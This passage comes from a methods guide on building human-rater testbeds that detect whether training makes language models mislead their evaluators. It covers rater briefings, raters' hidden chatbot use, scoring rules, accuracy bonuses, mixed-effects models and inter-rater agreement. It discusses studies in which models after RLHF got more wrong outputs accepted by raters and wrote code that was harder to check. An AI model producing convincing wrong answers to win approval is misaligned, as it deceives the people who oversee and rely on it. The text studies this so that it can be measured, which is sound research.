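- a prompt to think about accuracy;
- a description of the strategies, with practice in recognizing them;
- a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false;
- the description and the reminder together.

Each participant then rated the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written all the false ones. The main outcome was discernment, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

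| Effect of the full briefing, compared with none | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment, all claims | +0.23 points | *p* = 0.39 |
| Discernment, unfamiliar claims | +0.42 points | 95% interval 0.03 to 0.80 |
| Discernment, familiar claims | +0.04 points | 95% interval −0.43 to 0.50 |
| Belief in false claims | −0.23 points | *p* = 0.042, exploratory |

Belief in true claims was nearly the same in all five groups (5.08 to 5.09), so the briefing did not make people more suspicious of everything. The average gain in discernment was 0.15 standard deviations. With about 150 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects about twice that size, so it can't settle whether the briefing has a small average benefit. A secondary measure, the chance that a participant rated a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% to 80% (*p* = 0.047).

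The result for unfamiliar claims is more promising, because raters in a testbed usually judge material they do not know. In a preregistered test, the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity (*p* = 0.0004). But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their answers. Of the people given a strategy briefing, 85% finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the others, so those who remained in the briefed groups may have been more motivated.

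Guo and colleagues also gave the briefing to GPT-4o-mini, told to answer as simulated Americans. Its discernment rose by 1.29 points, more than five times the average gain among people. Researchers who test their instructions on simulated raters could therefore badly overestimate the effect on real ones.

Whether to brief raters depends on the claim the study is meant to support. Briefed raters are reasonable stand-ins for professional reviewers, but not for ordinary users. In either case, the instructions must not give either model an advantage. For example, a warning about invented quotations would help raters catch them, making a model that invents quotations look less misleading, but it wouldn't help raters catch another model's subtle logical mistakes. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing the instructions before they read any outputs, or by drawing the warnings equally from both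 models' errors.

### Raters who use AI themselves

If a rater asks a chatbot whether an answer is right and passes on its verdict, that part of the study tests an AI judge instead of a person. The verdicts may become more accurate and still misrepresent how people judge the answers. Suppose that raters working alone accept 40% of one model's wrong answers and 60% of the other's, and that a chatbot accepts 30% of each model's wrong answers. If 30% of the verdicts come from the chatbot, the measured rates are 37% and 51%, and the difference between the models shrinks from 20 points to 14.

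Having every rater judge both models does not fully solve this problem. Raters may turn to a chatbot more often when an output is hard to check, and the programs written after RLHF were harder to read. The chatbot would then replace more human verdicts for the RLHF model than for the other model.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues report how common this was. Wen and colleagues removed half of their 20 programmers after the trial, but do not say how many had cheated and how many had been careless. Even an exact count would leave out anyone who cheated without being caught. Assistants have become much better at programming since that study, so the temptation to cheat is probably greater now.

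Each safeguard in these studies is incomplete. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in the programming task so that raters could not paste the code into ChatGPT. This slows cheating, which matters under a ten-minute limit, but a rater can still give a chatbot a screenshot. Disabling copying also stops honest raters from moving the code to their own editor.

Checking whether raters' written reasons sound like a chatbot catches only careless cheats. A rater can ask a chatbot for a verdict and then explain it in their own words. The check may also cast suspicion on an honest rater who writes polished prose. This mistake would have been especially likely with the professional writers and editors in the question-answering task.

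The screen recordings in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment deter violations more strongly than a ban alone, and they let the researchers check doubtful cases. But the recordings do not show a phone beside the keyboard, and somebody has to watch them. The researchers also allowed substitutions, and at least one participant passed the work to another person, so a recording does not prove who is doing the task.

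Supervised sessions on computers without access to AI tools give the best protection against hidden AI use, but they are expensive and limit the study to people who can attend. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the study online and a smaller part under supervision, with the same kinds of raters and the same outputs. If the difference between the models is clearly larger under supervision, hidden AI use is one likely reason, although raters may also work more carefully when watched.

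Researchers can also guarantee online raters' payment and then ask whether they used AI. Some who did will still deny it, so the answers give only a minimum estimate of how many raters used it. For more evidence, researchers can compare each rater's verdicts with those of popular chatbots, particularly on items where the chatbots make a mistake that people rarely make. A close match justifies looking at the recording but does not prove cheating.

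Some reviewers use AI tools in their ordinary work, and a study of these reviewers should allow the tools. The researchers can randomly assign raters to work with or without an assistant, give the same one to everyone in the first group, and record its output. Comparing the two groups would show whether the assistant helps people notice a model's errors or makes them more confident in accepting those errors.

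## Pay and rewards for accuracy

Whether a rater checks an output carefully, guesses, or hands the job to a chatbot depends partly on what the study pays for. Researchers can pay for three things:

- **Base pay** is a fixed amount for doing the task. It compensates raters for their time, but a careless rater earns as much as a careful one.
- **A bonus for correct verdicts** gives raters a reason to check. It does not reward them for saying how sure they are.
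- **A bonus for honest confidence** depends on the probability that a rater states, and is larger the closer that probability comes to the truth.

Bonuses for confidence are the hardest to design, because a sensible-looking formula can reward exaggeration.

### Proper scoring rules

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Suppose her payment equals the probability she reported for the weather that occurs. An honest forecast earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average. If she claims to be certain of sun, she earns 0.70 on average, so she does better by hiding her doubts.

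A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people earn most, on average, by reporting the probability they really believe. The best known is the quadratic rule. For a yes-or-no question, *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) defines it as

score = 1 − (y − q)²

In a deception testbed, q would be the rater's stated probability that the output is correct, and y would be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the rater really believes that the probability is p, the average score they can expect is

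p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. For a rater who is 80% sure that an output is correct, the scores are:

| Stated probability | Score if correct | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
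| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Researchers can convert the score into money by multiplying it by any positive amount and adding any fixed sum. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes that the rule remains proper after both changes. But raters gain little from being precise. If a full score is worth $3, a rater who overstates their confidence by ten percentage points loses three cents on average.

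### How Wen and colleagues paid their raters

For programs, Wen and colleagues used a payment rule that was not proper. If p is the probability that the rater's verdict is right, the payments were:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8p |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2p |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 |

Full confidence pays more on average than 75% confidence when 1 + 8p > 2 + 2p, or p > 1/6, where p is the probability that the rater's verdict is correct. A rater who chooses the more likely verdict always has a p of at least 1/2, and so maximizes earnings by never reporting doubt. At p = 0.75, claiming certainty earns $7.00 on average, while honestly reporting 75% earns $3.50. Even a rater with logarithmic utility, a common model of risk aversion in which every doubling of a payment is equally valuable, would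 claim certainty at any p above 0.46.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule. They used it to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as true probabilities.

The study's main results rest on yes-or-no verdicts, and the rule gives raters a reason to report these honestly. A rater who claims full confidence can expect to earn more by approving programs they think are probably correct and rejecting those they think are probably wrong. But the rule also encourages undecided raters to guess. About half of their guesses would be approvals, whereas an "unsure" answer counted as not approving. If raters were undecided on 30 of 100 wrong programs, guessing would add about 15 percentage points to the false positive rate. This could affect the comparison if one model's errors left more raters undecided than the other's.

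The confidence data can still be used to compare the two models. Raters worked under the same rule for both, so the rule alone cannot explain a shift in confidence. A report of 75% is also more informative than a report of 100%, because the rater gave up money to make it. Raters made most of their additional wrong acceptances of programs after RLHF at 75% confidence, although the rule favoured 100%, which suggests that their doubts were genuine.

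Raters might report 100% because they were sure or because they had worked out that it was the best strategy, so the data may not show real changes in confidence. The data are also poor evidence about calibration, which weakens the finding that raters became better calibrated on programs from the model trained on true correctness.

### Rewarding effort and honesty together

Wen and colleagues could have kept the same highest and lowest payments under a proper scoring rule by paying $1 plus $8 times the quadratic score. A verdict given at full confidence would earn $9.00 if right and $1.00 if wrong. At 75% confidence, it would earn $8.50 if right and $4.50 if wrong. "Unsure" would earn $7.00. Raters would earn the most on average by choosing the option nearest to their real confidence, switching from "unsure" to 75% at 62.5% confidence and from 75% to 100% at 87.5%.

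Researchers might avoid this rule partly because it has a drawback. The table shows the average payment for a rater who always chooses the most profitable report.

| Chance of a right verdict | Wen and colleagues' rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no checking) | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $7.50 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $8.20 |

A rater who raises their accuracy from 50% to 75% by checking gains $2.00 under the original rule but only 50 cents under the quadratic one. Fifty cents is a weak incentive for ten minutes of work. Larger payments would restore the incentive but make the study more expensive, and researchers cannot reasonably fine raters for being wrong.

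For question answering, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 otherwise. A rater who guessed would earn $2.25 on average, and one who was right 90% of the time would earn $2.85. Raters also reported their confidence, but the stated payments were the same for 75% and 100%, so raters had no financial reason to exaggerate or to choose a level carefully. Wen and colleagues do not specify what "unsure" earned. If it earned $1.50, a guess would have paid better on average, yet many raters chose "unsure" for the model trained on true correctness.

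The two tasks rewarded confidence differently, so a reported confidence of 100% in a program does not mean the same as 100% in an answer about a passage.

### Whether proper rules produce honest reports

A proper rule encourages honest reports only if people try to maximize their expected score. Under a quadratic rule that pays money, a cautious person may report something closer to 50% than they believe, because the payment then varies less. Economists developed the binarized scoring rule to avoid this problem. It uses the quadratic score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, so an honest report gives the best chance of winning, regardless of the person's attitude to risk.

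*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this rule on students who already knew the right answer. The researchers told them the probability, such as eight in ten, that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report how likely red was for a chance to win $8. All participants heard that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 received different amounts of detail about the rule.

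| Information about the rule | False reports, all cases | False reports, true probability not 50% | Reports shifted towards 50%, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Showing participants detailed information about the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. They could see that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up, and some said afterwards that they had chosen it for that reason. The temptation to report a number closer to 50% is greatest for people who are nearly certain. Someone who is 99% sure but reports 89% lowers their chance of winning by about one percentage point if they are right, and raises it from 2% to 21% if they are wrong. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive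 Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards 50%, but it reanalysed the same data, so it is not independent evidence.

This bias could hide a difference between training procedures. Suppose raters are 60% confident in one model's wrong answers and 80% confident in the other's. If they report values halfway between their beliefs and 50%, they will report 55% and 65%, and the difference will shrink from 20 points to 10. Danz and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants saw no figures about the rule, as in the original experiment, but the gap disappeared when participants saw the figures.

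Online studies also give little reason to pay raters for accurate confidence reports. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took participants more time and led to larger errors than asking them without rewarding accuracy. Participants who were better at reasoning about probability made these errors too. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found no difference in average accuracy between that rule and a flat fee when participants reported probabilities they had been given, though the flat fee was quicker. However, Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paying for accurate beliefs worked better than not paying.

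These comparisons of accuracy come mainly from tasks in which researchers gave participants the relevant probability, or enough information to work it out, so forming a belief took little effort. The comparisons are good evidence about how people report confidence, but not about how hard raters will check a program. For a testbed, this favours paying raters for correct verdicts and asking for their confidence separately, without a reward. If researchers do use a proper scoring rule, they can tell raters that honest reports pay best and offer the formula on request. In Danz and colleagues' study, only one of the 60 people in the group without figures asked for the formula.

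### A bonus that made no clear difference

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested a financial incentive as well as whether reading arguments for both answers helps. They randomly chose half of the 192 participants to read those arguments before questioning GPT-3.5. All participants were eligible for a £6 bonus, but only some in each half knew about it.

Each participant answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Before and after the conversation with the model, they stated the probability that their answer was correct. Base pay was £18.16 for a little over an hour, including a tutorial and reasoning tests, and the bonus was worth about a third of the base pay.

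Participants raised the probability they gave the model's original answer from 53% to 81%. On average, they multiplied its odds by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Reading both arguments made people less deferential. Those who read both multiplied the odds by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for those who did not.

Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, on the probability participants gave to the correct answer, or on how much they followed the model, and it did not affect calibration. Participants who knew about the bonus were significantly less accurate than the model alone. Those who did not know were also less accurate than the model, but not significantly. These results do not suggest that the bonus helped, though they do not show that it did harm.

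The experiment is a weak test of paying for accuracy, mainly because the bonus did not depend on whether participants answered correctly. To decide who earned it, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate the participant's questioning strategy, and gave it a new question. They repeated this for 72 questions, on which the model normally scored 75%. A participant earned £6 only if the imitation raised that score by at least ten percentage points, so someone could answer all four questions correctly and still miss the bonus. Nobody earned it. The most successful participant's conversations raised the score to 84.9%, just below the 85% required.

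Participants had no way to judge their chance of earning the bonus. Someone who thought the chance was 5% would have valued the bonus at 30 pence. The experiment was also small. Each group gave about 384 answers, roughly 71% of them correct, so the difference in accuracy has a standard error of at least 3.3 points. If the bonus had raised accuracy by five points, the study would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

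### Performance pay, effort and quality

*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that performance pay increases effort, although its task was writing. The researchers asked 1,491 volunteers in the United States to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Some volunteers, chosen at random, could earn one cent per point on a 100-point quality rating, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best. The researchers also varied whether volunteers expected people or an AI system to rate the messages.

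Performance pay increased writing time by 42 seconds, or 14%, when the raters were people, and by 26 seconds, or 8.8%, when the rater was an AI system. It did not reduce the time volunteers spent on an optional extra task, which might have fallen if payment had weakened their wish to help.

But time was only weakly related to quality. Writing for an additional 162 seconds (one standard deviation) was associated with a quality increase of 0.08 standard deviations, so 42 seconds would correspond to a gain of only 0.02. The relationship could be stronger for checking, since an extra minute may be enough to run the test that exposes a bug, or weaker if raters lack the knowledge to recognize the error. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, raters already used all of their time, so a larger bonus could have helped only by making them use it better.

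The difference between human and AI evaluation suggests that a bonus works better when people trust the scoring. Volunteers thought the AI system was worse than human evaluators at identifying effective messages, and this belief explained more of the drop in effort than doubts about fairness or transparency did. Researchers running a testbed could therefore explain to raters how experts chose the gold labels.

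### Why a pass mark can limit effort

Companies that buy annotations usually cannot check every one. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer cannot observe how hard a worker tries. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator does well enough on "golden questions", whose answers the company already knows. The annotator weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort of working carefully.

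More golden questions let the company measure quality more precisely, but they also make it safer for annotators to aim just above the pass mark. Suppose that the mark is 80%, and an annotator who could reach 90% accuracy considers working less hard and reaching 85%:

| Golden questions | Chance of passing at 90% accuracy | Chance of passing at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 93% |

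The lower effort reduces the chance of a bonus by 11 percentage points with 10 questions and by about 7 with 100. In Liu and colleagues' model, effort moves towards the pass mark as the number of questions grows, unless the company adjusts the mark and the payments. The company's loss from not observing effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Increasing n from 25 to 100 cuts that quantity by a little more than half.

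The model assumes that annotators dislike risk and know how their effort affects their results. Liu and colleagues tested kinds of golden question, not levels of pay, in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Realistic questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

A testbed has a gold label for every output, so the study can pay raters a bonus for each correct verdict instead of using a pass mark. A rater who is already doing well then still gains by checking the next output. Raters should not see their results until the study ends, or they will learn from the payments which kinds of output are wrong.

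### Should test raters be paid like annotators?

The main argument for paying raters the way annotators are paid is that raters in a testbed should resemble the people whose judgements shape the model. Developers often cannot pay those people for accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that language annotation tasks usually have no clearly correct label, and that quality control relies on an honour code or laborious checks by experts. Users of public comparison websites may have no financial reason to be careful. Raters who earn $9 for a correct verdict probably check more thoroughly than either group, so their false positive rates may be lower than those in ordinary feedback.

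Paying for accuracy, on the other hand, makes a positive result harder to dismiss. If raters lose money whenever a wrong answer fools them and still accept more of one model's errors, indifference is an unlikely explanation. It can also make a real difference easier to see. Suppose that careful raters accept 30% of one model's wrong answers and 50% of the other's, while careless raters accept 70% of both:

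| Share of raters who are careful | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (flat pay) | 54% | 62% | 8 points |
| 80% (accuracy bonus) | 38% | 54% | 16 points |

In this example the bonus lowers both false positive rates but doubles the difference between them. If the second model's errors fool only people who do not check, a bonus would instead remove most of the difference.

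A bonus also affects how readily raters approve outputs. If correct approvals and correct rejections earn the same amount, raters do best by approving any output they think is more likely correct than not. If a correct rejection earns $3, a correct approval earns $1 and mistakes earn nothing, they do best by approving only when they are more than 75% confident that the output is correct. Unequal rewards could suit a study of medical or security reviewers, for whom accepting an error is worse than rejecting a correct output, but a study of general annotators should use equal rewards.

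In a study that compares training procedures, adequate base pay plus a bonus for each correct verdict is the better default because it helps rule out carelessness as an explanation for raters' errors. Researchers who also want to describe ordinary annotation can randomly assign some raters to flat pay. Both groups should earn about the same on average, so that the comparison measures the effect of rewarding accuracy rather than of paying more.

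## Differences between raters and between test items

Two raters with the same pay, instructions and time limit can still reach opposite verdicts on the same output. How much this matters depends on how many raters and questions a study uses. Suppose a study collects 100 verdicts on wrong outputs from each of two models, and raters accept 40% of the first model's and 60% of the second's. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large if 200 people each judged a different question, but if ten people all judged the same 20 questions, two gullible raters or three unusual questions could account for most of it.

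### Where the variation comes from

Verdicts on wrong outputs vary for five main reasons, which affect a comparison of two training procedures differently.

| Source | Example | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient and strict raters | One rater approves almost everything | Cancels out if every rater judges both models equally often |
| Easy and hard questions | One story is so confusing that any answer looks plausible | Cancels out if both models answer the same questions |
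| Raters who respond differently to a procedure | One rater looks up quotations, so invented ones rarely work | Remains, but shrinks with more raters |
| Questions on which a procedure is unusually misleading | One passage makes a false quotation easy to invent | Remains, but shrinks with more questions |
| Leftover noise | A tired rater misses an error they would usually catch | Remains, but shrinks with more verdicts |

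*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) makes the same distinction for psychology experiments. When every participant takes part in both conditions, differences between participants' average responses do not add to the uncertainty about the effect, but differences in how participants react to the conditions do.

A rater may also know the answer to a particular question. If each rater judges a question only once, researchers cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from noise.

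### A model with terms for raters and questions

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates all these sources together. It suits a crossed design, in which many raters judge many items. For the wrong outputs, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x + aᵣ + bᵣx + cᵢ + dᵢx

Here p is the probability that rater r approves the wrong output on question i, and x is −½ for the first procedure and +½ for the second. The left side is the log-odds of approval. The terms on the right are:

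- **β₀**, the log-odds of approval for a typical rater and question, midway between the two procedures.
- **β₁**, the difference between the procedures, which is what the study is trying to measure.
- **aᵣ**, how lenient rater r is in general.
- **bᵣ**, how much more or less than average the choice of procedure affects rater r.
- **cᵢ**, how easily a wrong answer to question i passes in general.
- **dᵢ**, how much more or less than average the choice of procedure matters on question i.

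The model has no separate term for noise, because a probability between 0 and 1 already leaves each verdict partly to chance.

If β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 0.81, a typical rater approves 40% of the first model's wrong outputs and 60% of the second's. A lenient rater with aᵣ = 1 approves 64% and 80%. The difference in log-odds is the same for both raters, but the lenient rater's approval rate rises by fewer percentage points because it starts closer to 100%. A rater with bᵣ = −0.81 approves both models' wrong outputs equally often.

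The β terms are "fixed effects", which would be the same if researchers repeated the study with other people and questions. The other four are "random effects". The model treats the raters and questions as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each effect varies across those populations, usually assuming a bell curve centred on zero. If bᵣ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second procedure misleads most raters more than the first does, but about 5% of raters show the opposite effect.

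If researchers code the procedures as 0 and 1 instead of −½ and +½, the spread of aᵣ describes leniency only toward the model whose procedure is coded 0, as Judd and colleagues point out. β₁ describes a typical rater on a typical question, so researchers should average the statistical model's predictions over all raters and questions to report false positive rates.

If the data include correct outputs, the model also needs a term for whether the output is correct and a term for the interaction between correctness and the training procedure. Without them, β₁ would measure only a change in approval.

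### What happens when the analysis ignores raters

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an invented test of two cat foods. A researcher serves both recipes every day for 28 days and measures how much is left. A standard test that treats the 56 meals as independent gives *p* = 0.09 in favour of the second recipe. But only seven cats took part, and a few of them may prefer that recipe. The 56 meals are therefore weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 independent meals would be.

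Adding a term for each cat's appetite, the equivalent of aᵣ, does not solve this. It makes the test more sensitive by removing some noise, but every meal by the same cat still counts as new evidence about which recipe cats prefer. Barr and colleagues warn that models with only this kind of term can produce false positives at "catastrophically high" rates. They recommend including every random effect that the design allows, which for most testbeds means bᵣ and dᵢ as well as aᵣ and cᵢ. Models this complex sometimes fail to converge on an estimate, so researchers need to plan for that.

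Ignoring differences between raters can produce many false positives. Suppose ten raters each judge 100 wrong outputs from each of two models, and the models are equally misleading on average, but the difference between them varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average difference over ten raters then has a standard error of about 5 points. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and about 40% of such studies will then show a significant difference instead of the intended 5%.

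*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) found a similar rate using real annotations. Sixty people rated summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, and another 60 rated them for repetition. Each article had five summaries, four by AI systems and one reference. The researchers divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and three people rated every summary in each block on a seven-point scale.

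They then fitted a mixed-effects model to the ratings and used it to simulate new studies. In these simulations the systems were equally good, but raters and articles varied as they had in the real data. Any significant difference between systems was therefore a false alarm. With 100 articles, three ratings per summary and a standard t-test at the 5% level, the result depended on the total number of raters:

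- With three raters who each judged everything, about 40% of simulated studies gave a false alarm.
- With 60 raters, the rate was still about three percentage points above the intended 5%.
- Only when each rater judged a single article, and the ratings for each article were averaged, did the rate fall to 5%.

This mistake was probably common. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations published between 2017 and 2019 and found that only 26 fully described how raters were assigned. Almost all of those 26 used a few raters who judged every summary, the arrangement that produces the most false alarms.

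Using few raters also makes real differences harder to detect. When Steen and Markert put the differences between systems back into the simulation and analysed the data correctly, statistical power fell sharply with only a few raters, even though the number of ratings stayed the same. The exact rates depend on how much people disagree about summaries and could be higher or lower for judgements of correctness.

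### Why questions need the same treatment

Suppose 1,000 raters judge two models' wrong answers to the same five questions, and on four of these the second model happened to produce a very convincing argument. Nearly all raters will approve more errors from the second model than from the first, so a test across raters will give a tiny *p*-value. This is good evidence that another 1,000 people would also believe these answers, but poor evidence that the model's errors on five other questions would be as convincing.

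The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about experiments on language in 1973. As Barr and colleagues summarise it, words and sentences have peculiarities just as people do, and researchers who present the same word to many participants cannot count each response as independent evidence. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a language, not only the words they chose. Treating those words as the whole language became known as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

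Clark proposed a statistic that accounts for people and words together. Researchers calculate one test across participants, F₁, and another across items, F₂. Each F is larger when the effect is large compared with its variation. They then combine them:

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Many researchers instead accepted a result if both tests were significant separately, which is a weaker standard. If F₁ and F₂ are both 5, each passes the threshold of about 4 for a study of ordinary size, but min F′ is only 2.5. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, requiring both tests to be significant produced more false alarms as effects varied more between people and items. Relying on just one test can be much worse. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that either test alone could exceed the intended error rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. They also found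 that min F′ is too conservative when items vary little, which is one reason to prefer a mixed-effects model.

Variation between questions also limits how much additional raters can help. Suppose the difference between two procedures varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 25 questions, the average difference has a standard error of at least 6 points, however many raters take part. If the true average difference is 10 points, even a study with unlimited raters would find it significant less than 40% of the time. To raise this limit, the researchers need more questions.

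*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new test materials, often more of them, as well as new participants. Showing the same outputs to new raters would confirm that those outputs are misleading, but the results would still depend on any peculiarities of the original questions. In reading tasks, several questions may concern the same passage, so a study with 100 questions about ten passages has an effective sample of fewer than 100 items.

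### How many raters made more errors after RLHF

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few unusually credulous raters could have produced their results. They compared each rater's error rates on the starting model's outputs and the RLHF model's outputs, then ran a paired t-test. This test divides the average change by its standard error, so it accounts for how much the change varied between raters.

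| Comparison | Raters in the study | Share whose error rate rose | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 35 | 71% | 0.003 |
| Questions, general reward | 35 | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 10 | 90% | 0.049 |

No whole number of people out of 35 gives 76%, so at least one rater was probably missing from that comparison.

The results for question answering are fairly strong. A *p*-value of 0.003 with about 35 raters implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a third of the measured increase to 1.6 times it. The programming result is much less precise, with an interval from almost zero to twice the measured increase. But one extreme rater cannot explain it, because nine out of ten raters got worse, which would happen only about 1% of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

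The raters whose error rates did not rise may have been no harder to mislead than the others. The study's 150 hours of judging would allow about one verdict per output, or roughly seven verdicts per model from each rater in a question-answering comparison. With so few verdicts, more than a third of raters would show no increase by chance, even if the task-specific reward had affected everyone equally.

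These tests use each rater's overall error rate, so their *p*-values do not apply to the rise in the false positive rate, which is the study's most direct evidence of deception.

Second, a test across raters supports a claim about new raters, not about new questions. This matters less here than if everyone had judged the same questions. Wen and colleagues assigned questions at random, so raters probably had largely different sets, and some of the variation between questions would have shown up as variation between raters. But different people judged the two outputs for each question, and the t-test ignores the link between their verdicts. A mixed-effects model of the verdicts on wrong outputs would have addressed both limits.

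### Agreement between raters

Many studies report how often raters agree as a sign of quality. Three measures are common.

**Cohen's kappa** compares two raters' agreement with what they would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In Cohen's kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same approval rate but gave verdicts at random. If two raters each approve 80% of outputs, they would be expected to agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is only 0.19.

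**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if each judges only some of the items. It can count large disagreements more heavily. On a five-step confidence scale, a common version counts a disagreement between 0% and 100% sixteen times as much as one between 75% and 100%.

**The intraclass correlation** is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between items. On the log-odds scale, and for a single model's outputs, it is

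ICC = var(c) / [var(c) + var(a) + 3.29]

The noise in a logistic model has a variance of 3.29. If the variance is 1.44 between items and 0.64 between raters, items account for 27% of the total variation (an intraclass correlation of 0.27), raters for 12%, and noise for the rest.

None of these measures uses the gold label, so none can show whether raters are right. In this invented example, all three raters give the same verdicts:

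| Output | Gold label | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| B | Correct, but badly explained | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| C | Wrong | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| D | Wrong | Approves | Approves | Approves |

Kappa is 1 for every pair of raters, and alpha is also 1, but the false positive rate is 100% because the raters approved both wrong outputs. A very persuasive model could produce this pattern, so high agreement in a deception testbed doesn't show that the raters judged the outputs correctly.

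In the programming task, the same programs seem to have often misled different raters. Raters' judgements correlated at 0.49 with true correctness, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, the correlation between raters would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. It was actually 0.63.

A comparison can still be useful when agreement between raters is low. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes a survey of ten years of research on generated text in which almost all studies failed the usual reliability tests. The survey attributed much of the disagreement to real differences in people's knowledge, experience and motivation, which researchers cannot and should not eliminate.

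In the study of summaries, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18 to 0.43. Steen and Markert repeatedly divided the judgements into two halves with different raters and different articles, and found that the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. The averages therefore ranked the systems consistently even though individual ratings were unreliable. Designers of a testbed should not expect correlations this high, because a testbed often compares only two models whose outputs differ less than those five sets of summaries.

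Agreement is still useful for finding problems. If raters disagree about almost everything in a pilot study, the instructions may be unclear, or the questions may be so hard that raters are guessing.

### Majority votes or individual verdicts

When several people judge the same output, researchers can count each verdict or keep only the majority verdict. A majority vote changes the false positive rate, sometimes by a lot. The table assumes three raters judge each wrong output and make their mistakes independently.

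| Individual raters who approve | Outputs that the majority approves |
|---|---|
| 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

If three raters make independent errors, taking their majority verdict widens the gap between rates of 40% and 60% from 20 points to about 30, but narrows the gap between 80% and 90% from 10 points to about 8. If the raters all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't change the rates. A majority rate therefore depends on the size of the panel and how similar its members are, as well as on the model, so it isn't comparable with a rate based on individual verdicts.

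A majority vote is appropriate if a panel will make the real decision, or if the study needs the best possible answer for each item, as with gold labels. But most people read a chatbot's answer alone, and individual verdicts measure how often someone reading alone would accept an error.

Voting also discards information about who disagreed. Gehrmann and colleagues cite research that shows combined judgements under-represent some groups of annotators and recommends publishing each annotator's answers. A model that misleads only a third of people, such as those who already distrust vaccines, could look harmless in a testbed if the majority always outvoted them.

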